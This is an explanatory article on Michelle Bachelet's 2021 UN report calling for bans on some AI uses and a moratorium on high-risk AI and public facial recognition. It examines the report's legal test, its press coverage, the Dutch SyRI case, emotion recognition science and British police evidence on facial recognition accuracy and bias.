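# Michelle Bachelet's 2021 call for a moratorium on high-risk AI systems

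## What the report asked governments to do

In September 2021 Michelle Bachelet, then the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights, asked governments to ban any use of artificial intelligence (AI) that cannot comply with human rights law. She also asked them to declare a moratorium on AI systems that carry a high risk for those rights. Unlike the ban, the moratorium would end once stated conditions were met. She made the request in her office's report *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021, UN document A/HRC/48/31). She singled out remote biometric recognition in public spaces for suspension. This technology identifies people at a distance by comparing their faces, voices, gait or other bodily features with a database.

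The High Commissioner is the UN's chief human rights official and heads the Office of the High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) in Geneva. Bachelet, twice president of Chile, held the post from 2018 to 2022.

### A request about privacy

The Human Rights Council, a UN body of 47 elected States that commissions studies and adopts non-binding resolutions, requested the report. The Council adopted resolution 42/15 without a vote on 26 September 2019. Austria, Brazil, Germany, Liechtenstein and Mexico led the drafting and 55 States co-sponsored it, according to Sexual Rights Initiative's *Sexual Rights at HRC 42* (2019).

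In the 2019 resolution *The right to privacy in the digital age*, Member States of the UN Human Rights Council recognised that AI can pose serious risks to privacy, particularly when used for facial recognition, predicting behaviour or scoring individuals. They called on governments to review their surveillance practices and consider better legislation, but did not call for a ban or moratorium. They also asked the High Commissioner to hold a one-day expert seminar on how AI might affect the right to privacy "without proper safeguards", and then to write a report.

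OHCHR held the seminar online on 27 and 28 May 2020 because of the pandemic. In its concept note, *Expert seminar with the purpose of identifying how artificial intelligence* (2020), the office proposed that the session on legislation discuss the criteria for "banning or strictly limiting" particular applications, which it called "red lines". The report was due at the Council's forty-fifth session, in autumn 2020, but OHCHR postponed it, collected written submissions from governments and advocacy groups, and published it on 15 September 2021, the third day of the forty-eighth session.

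The report's recommendations are not binding. They open with the words "The High Commissioner recommends that States", and a High Commissioner has no power to give States orders. A government that kept selling or using face-scanning cameras broke no rule merely by ignoring this advice, but it might still have been breaking international law, because the test Bachelet applied comes from a treaty.

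### The legal test

That treaty is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which binds the States that have ratified it. Article 17 forbids "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with a person's privacy. An interference is unlawful if no law authorises it, or if the law that does fails to specify in detail the circumstances in which the State may interfere. An interference that a valid law permits is still arbitrary if it is unreasonable.

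OHCHR draws a test from these two words and from decisions of the UN committee that monitors the Covenant. The interference must have a basis in law and a legitimate aim. It must be necessary for that aim, and the State must choose the least intrusive option available. It must also be proportionate, meaning that its harm must not outweigh its benefit. It must leave the essence of the right intact, whatever the aim.

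Suppose a city wants face-scanning cameras at its main railway station. Under this test, officials would first have to assess whether the cameras can achieve the city's objective, how important that objective is, and how the cameras will affect everyone who walks past. If a less invasive method would work equally well, the city would have to use it. Officials would also have to consider the surveillance they already run, because Bachelet insists on assessing the cumulative effect of measures that interact, not each new one alone.

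Bachelet considers some measures disproportionate, such as a law that makes telecommunications companies retain everybody's communications data, or a rule that makes welfare recipients submit to biometric identification with no alternative. She uses the same reasoning to argue for banning some AI applications, since regulating a use makes little sense if it would be disproportionate whatever officials did to improve it.

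States must protect people from what companies do as well as from their own agencies. That is why Bachelet addressed the ban and the moratorium to governments, even though private firms build and sell most of the systems in question. Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, set out in the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously. She asked them for human rights due diligence (a continuing process of identifying, preventing and addressing the harm their activities may do), much more transparency, and remedies when they have contributed to harm, but not for a moratorium of their own. If due diligence shows that nobody can meaningfully mitigate the harms of a particular use, she expects the company or State to abandon that use.

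### Ban, suspend, regulate

The report makes this request in paragraphs 45 and 46 of the body and in paragraphs 59(c) and 59(d) of the recommendations. All four paragraphs follow the principle "The higher the risk for human rights, the stricter the legal requirements", which in practice gives three tiers.

In paragraph 59(c), Bachelet recommends that States expressly ban AI applications that "cannot be operated in compliance with international human rights law". She gives two examples in paragraph 45: social scoring by governments, in which a State rates individuals on their behaviour, and AI that sorts people into clusters on grounds on which the law prohibits discrimination. She sets no conditions for lifting the ban on either.

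In paragraph 59(c), Bachelet also called for a moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems that carry a high risk for human rights, "unless and until adequate safeguards to protect human rights are in place". She wanted to suspend them first because assessing and addressing risks takes time. In paragraph 59(d), she asked States to suspend the use of remote biometric recognition in public spaces, at least until the authorities can show that it is accurate, does not discriminate and complies with data protection standards. She did not ask for a permanent ban on it, though she welcomed recent efforts elsewhere "to limit or ban" real-time biometric recognition.

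For other AI systems, Bachelet called for rules that vary by sector and level of risk. Where harm to rights is likely, she wanted the law to require human supervision and human decisions. In paragraph 46, she also called for export controls to stop companies from selling surveillance technology abroad when the buyer might use it against journalists or human rights defenders.

The wording of the moratorium is inconsistent. In paragraph 45, Bachelet writes of suspending only the *use* of "potentially high-risk technology" until it is certain that such use "cannot violate human rights". In 59(c), she adds sale, drops "potentially", and requires only adequate safeguards. A legislature could plausibly enact adequate safeguards, but hardly any technology that police forces use, including ordinary cameras, could meet the standard in paragraph 45. In 59(d), she returns to use alone, but the paragraph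 is broader than her earlier example of "remote real-time facial recognition" because it is not limited to real-time use or to faces. Read literally, it would also cover searching recorded street footage for a particular person. The recommendations are the operative part of the report, so their version presumably counts, but Bachelet did not explain the differences.

The moratorium does not cover research and development. A company could go on designing and testing a system that governments were not allowed to buy, though a police trial on passers-by in a real street would presumably count as use. Bachelet still wanted due diligence from the design stage onwards, and she asked States to take care over the AI research they fund.

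The larger gap is that she never lists the high-risk systems. She names sectors where lawmakers should start because the stakes for individuals are particularly high: law enforcement, national security, criminal justice, social protection, employment, health care, education and finance. But a single sector can contain both high-risk and low-risk systems. Health care includes software that books appointments and software that decides who gets treated first, and surely only the second is a candidate for suspension. Her definition of AI doesn't narrow the category either. OHCHR notes that no generally accepted definition exists and uses the term for technologies that let computers "complement or replace specific tasks otherwise performed by humans", which includes a great deal of ordinary software. Bachelet cites the European Union's proposed AI Act, which the European Commission had published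 that April, as an example of risk-based regulation. The proposed Act uses "high-risk" for a defined legal category, but under her report each government would have to decide for itself which systems qualify.

Bachelet severely criticises some technologies without making clear whether they call for a ban or a moratorium. She writes that inferring people's emotions from their facial expressions "lacks a solid scientific basis", and that police who rely on it to decide whom to stop or to judge whether people are truthful risk undermining the right to a fair trial. She also holds that a prediction from software that forecasts crime or flags likely offenders should never by itself amount to reasonable suspicion, but she leaves open whether police may have such software at all.

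### Two earlier calls

Two years before Bachelet's call, David Kaye had also proposed suspending a technology until safeguards exist. Kaye was the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression, one of the independent experts whom the UN Human Rights Council appoints to report on a single subject, and he wrote the Council's report *Surveillance and human rights* (2019). The report dealt mainly with commercial spyware such as Pegasus, a product of the Israeli company NSO Group that gives its operator access to a target's phone. Kaye expressly excluded mass surveillance, but he included facial recognition in his survey of surveillance tools and cited reporting that the Chinese government used it with street cameras to pick out Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority, by their appearance.

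Kaye asked States to immediately suspend the "export, sale, transfer, use or servicing" of privately made surveillance tools until they had set up safeguards that met human rights standards, as quoted in WorldECR (2019), a publication on export controls. Bachelet's later call had the same structure and also covered both sale and use. Kaye's call had little immediate effect at the UN. According to Computer Weekly's *UN resolution ignores special rapporteur’s call for halt to spyware sales*, a resolution that year mentioned several relevant earlier reports but not Kaye's.

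Bachelet herself first called for a moratorium in June 2020, during the worldwide protests that followed the death of George Floyd in Minneapolis. She wanted a moratorium on facial recognition at peaceful demonstrations until States had met conditions such as independent oversight and due diligence, according to UN News' *Digital tools being used to track people as never before* (2020). Peggy Hicks, the office's director of thematic engagement, said at the time that a false match could lead to a wrongful arrest, and that the risk was substantially greater for women and people of colour.

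The 2021 report asks for much more than either of its predecessors, except on exports. It extends the suspension of facial recognition from protests to any public space, and one condition for lifting that suspension is that States carry out the 2020 recommendations. It also calls for a general moratorium on high-risk AI, which is broader than anything Kaye or Bachelet had requested before. Its request on exports is weaker. Bachelet had backed Kaye's call to stop granting export licences for surveillance technology, but the 2021 report mentions that call only in a footnote, and paragraph 46 asks for "robust export control regimes" instead.

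### The launch and its coverage

The report came out two months after journalists revealed how widely governments used Pegasus, and one day after Bachelet spoke about the scandal at a Council of Europe hearing. Hicks presented it in Geneva with Tim Engelhardt, a human rights officer in OHCHR's rule of law section. Engelhardt called the situation "dire" and said it had grown worse over the years. He welcomed the European Union's move towards stricter rules but did not expect a solution within the coming year. Hicks stressed that the office's request was limited. "This is not about not having AI," she told reporters, as quoted in the LA Times article *U.N. urges moratorium on use of AI that imperils human rights*. She argued that governments had started using AI in areas critical to human rights before they had any framework for doing it properly.

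OHCHR's press release, which the New Zealand site Scoop carried as *Artificial Intelligence Risks To Privacy Demand Urgent Action* (2021), limited the moratorium to systems that "pose a serious risk to human rights" and put the ban in a separate sentence. The UN's own news service left out that limit. The opening line of UN News' *Urgent action needed over artificial intelligence risks to human rights* (2021) refers to States placing moratoriums on the sale and use of "artificial intelligence (AI) systems", which would pause the whole technology. Hicks had said this was not the request. The American broadcaster NPR also left out the limit, in a story Michigan Public ran as *The U.N. Warns That AI Can Pose A Threat To Human Rights*. Its reporter also wrote that Bachelet had suggested AI's harms could outweigh its benefits, but she did not compare the two in her statement.

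Other outlets kept the qualifier but confused the ban with the moratorium. eMarketer's *UN AI moratorium request mirrors growing global unease over the technology* put government social scoring under the moratorium, alongside facial recognition. DW's *UN urges moratorium on some AI systems* (2021) opened by placing systems that rank people by behaviour or group them by ethnicity under the moratorium, but later reported that Bachelet wanted them prohibited. The mistake matters because a government could lawfully resume social scoring after a moratorium once it had some safeguards to point to, while Bachelet's position was that it should never do so. Thorbecke's *Citing human rights risks, UN calls for ban on certain AI tech* (2021), for ABC News, described both measures correctly in the text, but its headline announced a ban "until safeguards are set up".

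CyberScoop's *UN calls for human rights safeguards on artificial intelligence* wrongly reported that the UN had listed no specific tools to ban. The mistake is understandable because the two examples, social scoring and live face scanning, appear in paragraph 45 and not in the recommendations at the end, where a reporter on deadline would look. Keaten and O'Brien's Associated Press article, *UN urges moratorium on use of AI threatening human rights*, reported that governments should prohibit the first and halt the second, and added that Bachelet had not called for an outright ban on facial recognition.

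## The case for pausing until safeguards exist

Bachelet's case for a moratorium begins with the large amounts of data that AI systems usually need, which give companies and governments a reason to collect more about people, keep it longer and combine it with what others hold. OHCHR describes data brokers who acquire, merge and share personal information largely out of public view, and warns that merging files can reveal the people behind supposedly anonymous records. Software can then infer things that people never disclosed, such as their mental condition or political leanings. These inferences are only probabilities, but officials and employers act on them, sometimes without a human checking the result.

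Some of an AI system's inferences will be wrong, and software repeats its mistakes across everyone it processes. Suppose a fraud detector wrongly flags one honest claimant in a thousand. A caseworker with the same error rate might wrongly flag a handful of people in a career, but an agency that runs the software on two million honest claimants will wrongly flag 2,000 of them at once. Buyers also expect too much of these tools. OHCHR cites an analysis of hundreds of AI tools for diagnosing Covid-19 or predicting its risks, none of which was fit for clinical use.

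Errors on this scale matter more because people often can't find or challenge them. The systems are complex, governments and vendors keep them secret, and machine learning can produce results that are hard or impossible to explain. As a result, someone contesting the loss of a benefit and the judge reviewing the case have little information about how the decision was made.

The use of an AI system can spread faster than anyone can assess it. Peggy Hicks warned at the launch that without major changes "the harms will multiply with scale and speed and we won't know the extent", UN News reported. A wrongful arrest or a month without income is also hard to undo. So Bachelet wants systems assessed before they are used, with the burden of proof on whoever plans to use a risky one.

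The argument is strong where the harm is grave and hidden. Bachelet says little about the harm that waiting could cause, such as fraud that goes undetected or a missing child whom a camera might have helped find. Officials would weigh such harms when applying the necessity and proportionality test to a particular system, but Bachelet doesn't weigh them when she argues for the general moratorium. Presumably she thinks limiting it to high-risk systems solves the problem.

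### Evidence from four sectors

OHCHR illustrates the argument in four areas. In law enforcement, agencies feed arrest records, social media posts and travel records into software that forecasts where crime will happen or who will commit it. If police have long concentrated on one minority, their records reflect that, and the forecasts can send officers back to the same streets. A forecast can lead to a search or an arrest. Secrecy makes it especially hard to hold counter-terrorism forces to account. OHCHR offers little evidence on borders and refers readers to a separate UN report for detail.

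Public authorities also use AI to decide welfare entitlements and to choose which families childcare services should visit. Some of the data for these systems comes from social media companies and data brokers, and the private firms that run the systems may gain access to information about much of the population.

During the pandemic, employers brought monitoring software into workers' homes. Employers' health schemes gathered medical data that managers could combine with performance records. Workers may have to give up their privacy to keep a job. OHCHR also describes how a hiring algorithm that learns from a company's past preference for white, middle-aged men will mark down equally qualified women, people of colour and applicants of other ages.

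Online platforms recommend whatever holds users' attention, and so often promote sensational content. Some have suggested to survivors of violence that they befriend their attackers.

These cases show that harm occurs, but not how often, and they only partly match what Bachelet asks for. She wants lawmakers to start with sectors that include health care, education and finance, yet OHCHR lists all three as needing further analysis. OHCHR discusses online content in full, but it is not among those priorities, and it is unclear whether she would suspend any of the systems that rank it.

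### SyRI

The best-documented of OHCHR's examples is Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI), which the Dutch government used to look for benefit and tax fraud. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) explains how the system worked.

Two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax authority, would ask the Minister of Social Affairs and Employment to run a project. They could draw on 17 categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, property, housing, education, pensions, debts, benefits and health insurance. The judges found it hard to imagine any personal data that would not qualify. A state-designated foundation linked the files, replaced names with codes and compared the records with a "risk model", a set of indicators that each carried points. The lawmakers' examples of suspicious signs included a person who had several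 lock-up garages and registered multiple vehicles within a short time. If a record scored above a fixed cut-off, the foundation restored the name and sent the record to analysts at a government inspectorate, who decided whether to issue a risk report marking the person as worth investigating.

The report could stay in a register for two years, and officials didn't have to tell the person about it. The government admitted it had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts.

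Several civil society groups sued in March 2018, and a trade union federation joined them. They lost on some important points. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and a pressing social need, citing undisputed estimates of €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud. It also rejected the argument that SyRI was unlawful because it didn't work, holding that the State did not have to prove effectiveness in advance. Privacy First, one of the claimants, points to a June 2019 report in the newspaper *de Volkskrant* that SyRI had not detected a single fraudster.

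The State lost because nobody outside it could check the system. The State refused to disclose the risk model, arguing that citizens would adjust their behaviour, and told the court that SyRI was a simple decision tree that did not learn by itself. The Hague District Court said it could not verify this. No independent body reviewed a project as a whole before it began. Each agency judged whether its own data was necessary, and the committee that advised the minister was made up of bodies with an interest in catching fraud. The government had assessed the privacy impact of the legislation but not of the individual projects, although the court knew of only five. On 5 February 2020 the judges ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights and had no binding effect. They did not order the State to publish the risk models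 or destroy the data.

Philip Alston, then the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty, called the Dutch ruling against SyRI one of the first times a court anywhere had stopped such a system, according to Scoop's *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts* (2020). He had supported the claimants. OHCHR writes that SyRI led to "de facto discrimination", which goes further than the judges did. The court found a risk that SyRI would make links based on bias, for example against people with an immigrant background, and couldn't tell whether the State had dealt with it. The court added that using SyRI only in poor districts was not necessarily disproportionate.

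The narrower finding still fits Bachelet's argument well. The judges didn't need proof that SyRI had harmed anyone, because a State that cannot let others verify its safeguards has not justified the intrusion. The case also supports an objection to her call, since a national court stopped SyRI under existing law, without a moratorium. But the legislation had been in force for six years by then, nearly two of which passed between the summons and the judgment.

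### Emotion recognition

Disclosure and independent review might have fixed the defect in SyRI. Software meant to read emotions from faces has a more basic problem, because its premise may be false. The most thorough study OHCHR cites on this is *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review by Barrett, Adolphs and three colleagues. It covers studies of adults in different cultures, of infants and children, and of people blind from birth, and focuses on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise.

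Diagnosing anger from a scowl works only if angry people usually scowl (reliability) and people who are not angry rarely do (specificity). Barrett and colleagues found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but that the link is too weak on both counts to diagnose an emotion. The link also varies between cultures, between situations and even within a single situation. A scowl often communicates something other than an emotion; for example, a traveller who scowls at a departure board may be trying to read it.

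Human observers don't reliably infer emotions from faces either, so a developer can't fix the problem simply by training software on people's judgments of photographs. Software might correctly detect that a job applicant's brow has moved, but that doesn't establish what the movement means psychologically, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Emotion-Detection Applications Built on Outdated Science, Report Warns* (2019). Companies still claimed that their products could detect emotions. Microsoft advertised one that would detect eight states, including contempt and "neutral", from video of a face.

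Other research mostly points the same way. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios and found moderately reliable and specific expressions for only three of 13 emotions. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, a study in northern Tanzania, found little evidence that people everywhere read faces alike. By contrast, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* used a neural network on 45,231 videos of people's reactions and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?* (Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori, 2023) describes the question as still under debate.

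Faces clearly carry some information about emotion, but a police officer can't use a statistical pattern across thousands of videos to determine whether one suspect is lying. OHCHR objects to that use, and the evidence supports its objection. A moratorium is also a poor fit for emotion recognition by police, since better oversight would not make the inference valid.

### Why Bachelet singled out faces in public

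Bachelet's main objection to remote biometric recognition applies even when the technology makes no errors. People in a crowd have traditionally had some protection against being singled out. OHCHR's *Impact of new technologies on the promotion and protection of human rights* (2020) explains that ordinary video had already weakened that protection, but an officer still had to work out who was in the footage. Facial recognition can automatically identify many or all of the people in a crowd, and the live version can track them as they move. To find one person, a live system must process the face of everyone who passes the camera.

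People who expect the authorities to identify them may stay away from a demonstration or keep their opinions to themselves. Bachelet therefore treats the technology as a threat to assembly, association, expression and movement as well as to privacy. The reasoning is plausible, though OHCHR doesn't estimate how many people the technology deters. If the reasoning is right, a more accurate system could deter people more, because they would be less likely to expect it to miss them. Yet proving accuracy is one of the conditions authorities must meet to end the moratorium.

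### What would end the pause

Under paragraph 59(d), proof of data protection compliance and of no significant accuracy problems or discriminatory impacts is not enough to resume remote biometric recognition. States must also carry out five recommendations from paragraph 53(j) of the 2020 report, which OHCHR wrote for facial recognition at peaceful assemblies:

- **(i) Due diligence.** The State examines the risks to human rights before it installs the system and throughout the system's life.
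- **(ii) Oversight.** An independent body, such as a data protection authority, supervises the use. States should also "consider" requiring an independent body to authorise it in advance, and OHCHR would prefer a judicial one.
- **(iii) Data protection law.** Strict laws govern how the authorities collect, keep and analyse personal data, including facial templates, the digital representations that the software compares.
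- **(iv) Transparency.** The authorities consult the public, experts and civil society, and disclose what they are buying, from whom and how accurate it is.
- **(v) Private suppliers.** The State asks companies to carry out their own due diligence and to build data protection and non-discrimination into the product.

A determined government could do all of this. Some of it is fairly undemanding, since a State satisfies part of (ii) by considering something and part of (v) by making a request. Privacy International welcomed the 2020 report in *New UN High Commissioner report highlights the impact new technologies have* but observed that someone still had to determine the standards for deploying facial recognition.

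The 2021 report's wording is inconsistent, so the pause could end at very different points. If States wait until use "cannot violate human rights", as in paragraph 45, the pause might never end, because an officer can still misuse a lawful, accurate and well-supervised camera by pointing it at a union meeting. The "adequate safeguards" condition in paragraph 59(c) could end the pause too soon, because a parliament might claim to have met it as soon as it passes a law, before anyone knows whether the law works. Paragraph 59(d) falls between the two because the authorities must "demonstrate compliance", which requires evidence. But it gives no figure for a "significant" accuracy problem, and the words "at least until" allow a State to continue the pause even after the authorities have met every condition.

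Bachelet also does not say who would certify that any of these points has been reached. OHCHR lists bodies that could share in oversight, including data protection authorities, consumer agencies, equality bodies, courts and parliaments, but gives none of them this task. By default the decision would fall to the government, which may well want the cameras itself. The Dutch judges objected to something similar in SyRI, where agencies with an interest in the result reviewed their own projects.

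### A city's cameras, step by step

The city in the earlier example wants cameras at its main railway station to help police find people wanted for serious crimes. The police plan to use live facial recognition, which compares passing faces with a watchlist in real time.

The city must first show that the ban doesn't cover the scheme. It would have to prove that neither the watchlist nor the software sorts people by ethnicity or religion, and that ordinary police work could not find the same suspects equally well. If it fails on either point, the scheme cannot go ahead, whatever safeguards are added.

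Even if the scheme succeeds, it still falls under the moratorium. The city can't argue that its cameras are low-risk, because paragraph 45 gives real-time facial recognition as its example of potentially high-risk technology, and paragraph 59(d) covers all remote biometric recognition in public spaces.

To get out of the moratorium, the city needs test results from the station itself. Police choose how closely two faces must resemble each other to count as a match, so a vendor's figures for a different threshold prove little. If 50,000 people walked past the cameras each day and the system recognised the two who were on the watchlist, wrongly matching one passer-by in 1,000 to someone on the list would give police about 52 alerts a day, 50 of them false. At one in 10,000, they would get about seven, five of them false. The city would have to argue that its number of false alerts is not "significant",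 with no benchmark to refer to. It would also have to break the false alerts down by skin colour, sex and age, and explain why it chose this station and not one in a richer district.

The city would then have to meet the five conditions. For (i), officials would assess the scheme together with the cameras the city already runs, and do so again when the software changes. For (iv), they would consult residents, publish the supplier's name and the accuracy results, and put up signs telling passengers about the scanning. For (v), they would write due diligence into the contract and reject any vendor that refuses an independent audit, since OHCHR advises States to avoid risky systems that nobody can meaningfully audit. A city usually can't meet conditions (ii) and (iii) itself, because normally only the national parliament can create an independent regulator or pass a law requiring police to delete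 scans of faces that match nobody. A city that had done everything else might therefore still have to wait for years.

In 2020 OHCHR asked States never to use facial recognition to identify people peacefully taking part in an assembly. Under that request, even a city that met every condition could not leave the system running as usual when a peaceful march passes the station.

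## Those who wanted a ban and those who wanted no pause

Bachelet wanted governments to stop using facial recognition in public and perhaps resume later. Some campaigners and European regulators wanted a permanent ban, while British police and ministers saw no need to stop. Neither position began as a reply to her. The main calls for a ban date from June 2021, three months before her report, and the British statements come from 2025 and 2026 and concern a national law. Both positions are still relevant to her proposal, because supporters of a ban doubt that any safeguard could be adequate, while those who favor regulation question whether governments must stop using the technology as they develop safeguards.

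### A ban whatever the accuracy

Campaign groups demanded an outright ban on remote biometric recognition that enables mass surveillance or discriminatory targeted surveillance in the *Open letter calling for a global ban on biometric recognition technologies* (2021). According to Amnesty International (2021), more than 170 organisations joined the call, including Human Rights Watch and the digital rights group Access Now. They objected that the tools can "identify, follow, single out, and track people everywhere they go".

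Like Bachelet's concern about people avoiding demonstrations, that objection doesn't depend on error rates. Better accuracy could even strengthen it, because a system that misses almost no faces could follow people across a city without losing track of them.

Access Now joined more than 40 groups in asking the US government for a federal moratorium on facial recognition, because a moratorium would take the technology off the streets at once. But it called this only a step in the right direction and wanted a full ban because such tools "inherently undermine human and civil rights", according to Access Now's *Civil society to Biden administration*. One of its analysts also wanted companies to stop creating the technology, Access Now reported when it launched the open letter. Bachelet's call did not cover research and development.

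Two official bodies took a similar position two weeks after the letter. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. Their joint opinion on the proposed AI Act called for a general ban on using AI to recognise human features automatically in publicly accessible spaces, "in any context" (EDPB and EDPS, 2021). These features included gait, fingerprints, DNA, voice and keystrokes. The two bodies also wanted to prohibit social scoring by private companies, whereas Bachelet's example covered only governments.

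Their argument rests on people's expectation of being anonymous in public. The heads of the two bodies said that remote biometric identification "means the end of anonymity in those places" and might call into question the essence of the rights concerned, GRC World Forums reported. Under Bachelet's test, a measure that destroys the essence of a right fails whatever its benefits. If the two regulators are right, live facial recognition belongs with the uses she wanted to ban, and she was wrong to offer governments a way to resume using it.

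But they said only that the technology *may* reach the essence of these rights, which is not enough to justify a ban in every context. Such a ban would stop police from searching a station for a kidnapped child, even if the child were the only person on the watchlist and the system deleted every other face within a second. Someone who thinks this search is acceptable already believes that some safeguards can be enough, and disagrees with Bachelet only about how strict they should be.

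### Rules while the cameras run

The British government agrees with much of Bachelet's diagnosis. A minister announcing a consultation in December 2025 acknowledged legitimate concerns about how the State processes citizens' biometric data, but said the government wanted to support adoption "with a clearer legal framework" (Parallel Parliament, *Biometrics, Facial Recognition and Similar Technologies in Law Enforcement*, 2025). Eleven months later, the government described existing law as a patchwork and promised an independent watchdog, mandatory bias testing and a code of practice, but did not propose suspending any systems in the meantime (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026).

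Ministers and police justify this by what policing would lose in a pause. Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood called facial recognition the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching. Mark Rowley, head of London's Metropolitan Police, said policing "will fail if it is not allowed to keep pace with criminals", according to Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026). Sue Daley of techUK, a technology trade association, said its members also supported "clear, consistent regulation", which they consider crucial to public support.

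The best British evidence for the benefits of live facial recognition comes from Croydon in south London, where the Met ran fixed cameras on the high street from October 2025 to March 2026. The cameras scanned about 470,000 faces and produced one false alert, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. Police made 173 arrests, including suspects wanted for rape and kidnap. The Home Office says overall crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year, and offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21%.

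The arrests are solid evidence, but the fall in crime is much weaker evidence because a before-and-after figure with no comparison area can't separate the cameras' effect from everything else that changed. The Met also credited facial recognition for London's record-low murder rates at about that time, but most of the city's streets had no such cameras on most days.

Liang (2026) reported in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that British Transport Police, a separate force, spent £320,000 on a trial that scanned more than 500,000 faces at London stations. The trial produced one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition. How much a pause would hinder policing therefore depends heavily on where the cameras would have been. Arrest totals also overstate the effect, since police would have caught some of those arrested anyway, though nobody knows how many.

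### Is the software still biased?

Bachelet wanted use to resume only if there were no significant accuracy problems or discriminatory impacts. The UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the national measurement institute, has tested several of the systems that British police use. It measures the true positive identification rate, which is the share of people on the watchlist whom the system recognises, and the false positive identification rate, which is the share of people not on the watchlist whom the system matches to someone who is.

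In its first large evaluation, for the Met and South Wales Police, National Physical Laboratory (2023) tested live facial recognition, searches of stored images and searches that an officer starts on the spot. At the settings police used for live recognition, the system had an 89% chance of recognising someone on the watchlist. With 10,000 images on the list, it had at worst a one in 6,000 chance of wrongly matching a passer-by. NPL found no statistically significant difference in performance by age, gender or ethnicity. *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* describes NPL's later test of a rival product with the same method and dataset.

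Searches of stored images, in which an officer compares a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a shop's camera, with custody photographs in the Police National Database, gave a very different result. NPL found false positive identification rates of 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people, according to Quinn's *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias*. Over 10,000 searches for people who aren't in the database, that means about four false matches if they are all white and 550 if they are all black. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reports that these rates arose at a lower accuracy setting, so they don't describe every search that police run. But they show that a system can have an acceptable average error rate and still be much less accurate for one group.

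The replacement looks better. The Home Office commissioned a test of a new algorithm for a national matching service, published as *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025), and reports that the algorithm has no statistically significant bias. Police were due to start using a replacement in 2026, but in November 2026 the department said forces could roll out its new algorithm from 2027, so the old one will presumably stay in service until then.

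International rankings are of limited help. Policing Insight cites a leaderboard, apparently that of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), on which the top 16 algorithms all miss fewer than 1% of the people they should find, with false positives held at 0.3%. These overall figures don't show how accurate the algorithms are for each group, and they don't transfer well to street use. At a 0.3% false positive rate, the railway station with 50,000 passengers a day would get 150 false alerts daily, though its watchlist would probably be much shorter than a test database, leaving fewer chances for a false match.

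The latest evidence on bias in live facial recognition comes from police deployments on the street, and there is too little of it. Between September 2024 and September 2025, the Metropolitan Police recorded ten false alerts, eight of them involving black people. The force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*.

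Whether that is right depends on the ethnic mix of the people who walked past. If the software treated everyone alike and half the faces were black, chance would produce eight or more out of ten about once in 18 tries. If four in ten were black, it would do so about once in 81 tries. Statisticians would usually call only the second result significant. A count of passers-by by ethnicity at each site would do much to settle the question.

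NPL's controlled test suggests that the bias in live facial recognition is small at the right setting, but there is too little data from street use to confirm this. British police spent years using a seriously biased tool for database searches.

### Safeguards in practice

The history of that tool counts against the view that rules can catch up while use continues. The database search has been available since 2014. After the Home Office updated the algorithm in 2021, its tests the next year found more false positives for women than for men and differences between racial groups, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Police forces ran more than half a million searches between 2018 and 2024. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, learned of the bias only in late 2025, despite regular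 meetings with the Home Office and police. Its deputy commissioner called this disappointing in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Britain had an independent regulator and independent testing, two of the things Bachelet asked for, but nobody gave the regulator the test results.

Live recognition has a better record. In *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*, the Metropolitan Police says that no one has ever been arrested because of a false live alert. In the Croydon pilot's one false alert, officers stopped the person, quickly realised the mistake and let them go. According to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), the campaign group Big Brother Watch points to a man whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. Both claims can be true if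 that match came from a search of stored images.

Officers' checks clearly matter, but they may not be reliable. Defenders of facial recognition compare it with people, who are bad at matching strangers' faces. Policing Insight cites two standard tests in which human observers made errors of up to 32.5% and 34%. That is a fair point in favour of the software, but it is also a reason not to rely on an officer's eye to correct it. Officers in the street can ask for a name or a document, which presumably catches more mistakes than looking at the face again.

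Another safeguard is a limit on whom police may look for. The promised law would require use to be "intelligence led and proportionate", so that police scan only where they believe wanted people could be present. The Metropolitan Police (the Met) already describes its approach in Croydon as intelligence-led. The Met's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), a log of every deployment from 6 January to 16 October, shows long watchlists that hardly change in size from place to place. On 15 October the list held 18,525 people at Marble Arch in the West End and 18,527 in Croydon, about ten miles away. The similar lengths suggest, but don't prove, that the Met uses one list for all of London. With 18,000 names, officers could honestly believe that some wanted person might be present on almost any busy street, and the new rule would restrict very little.

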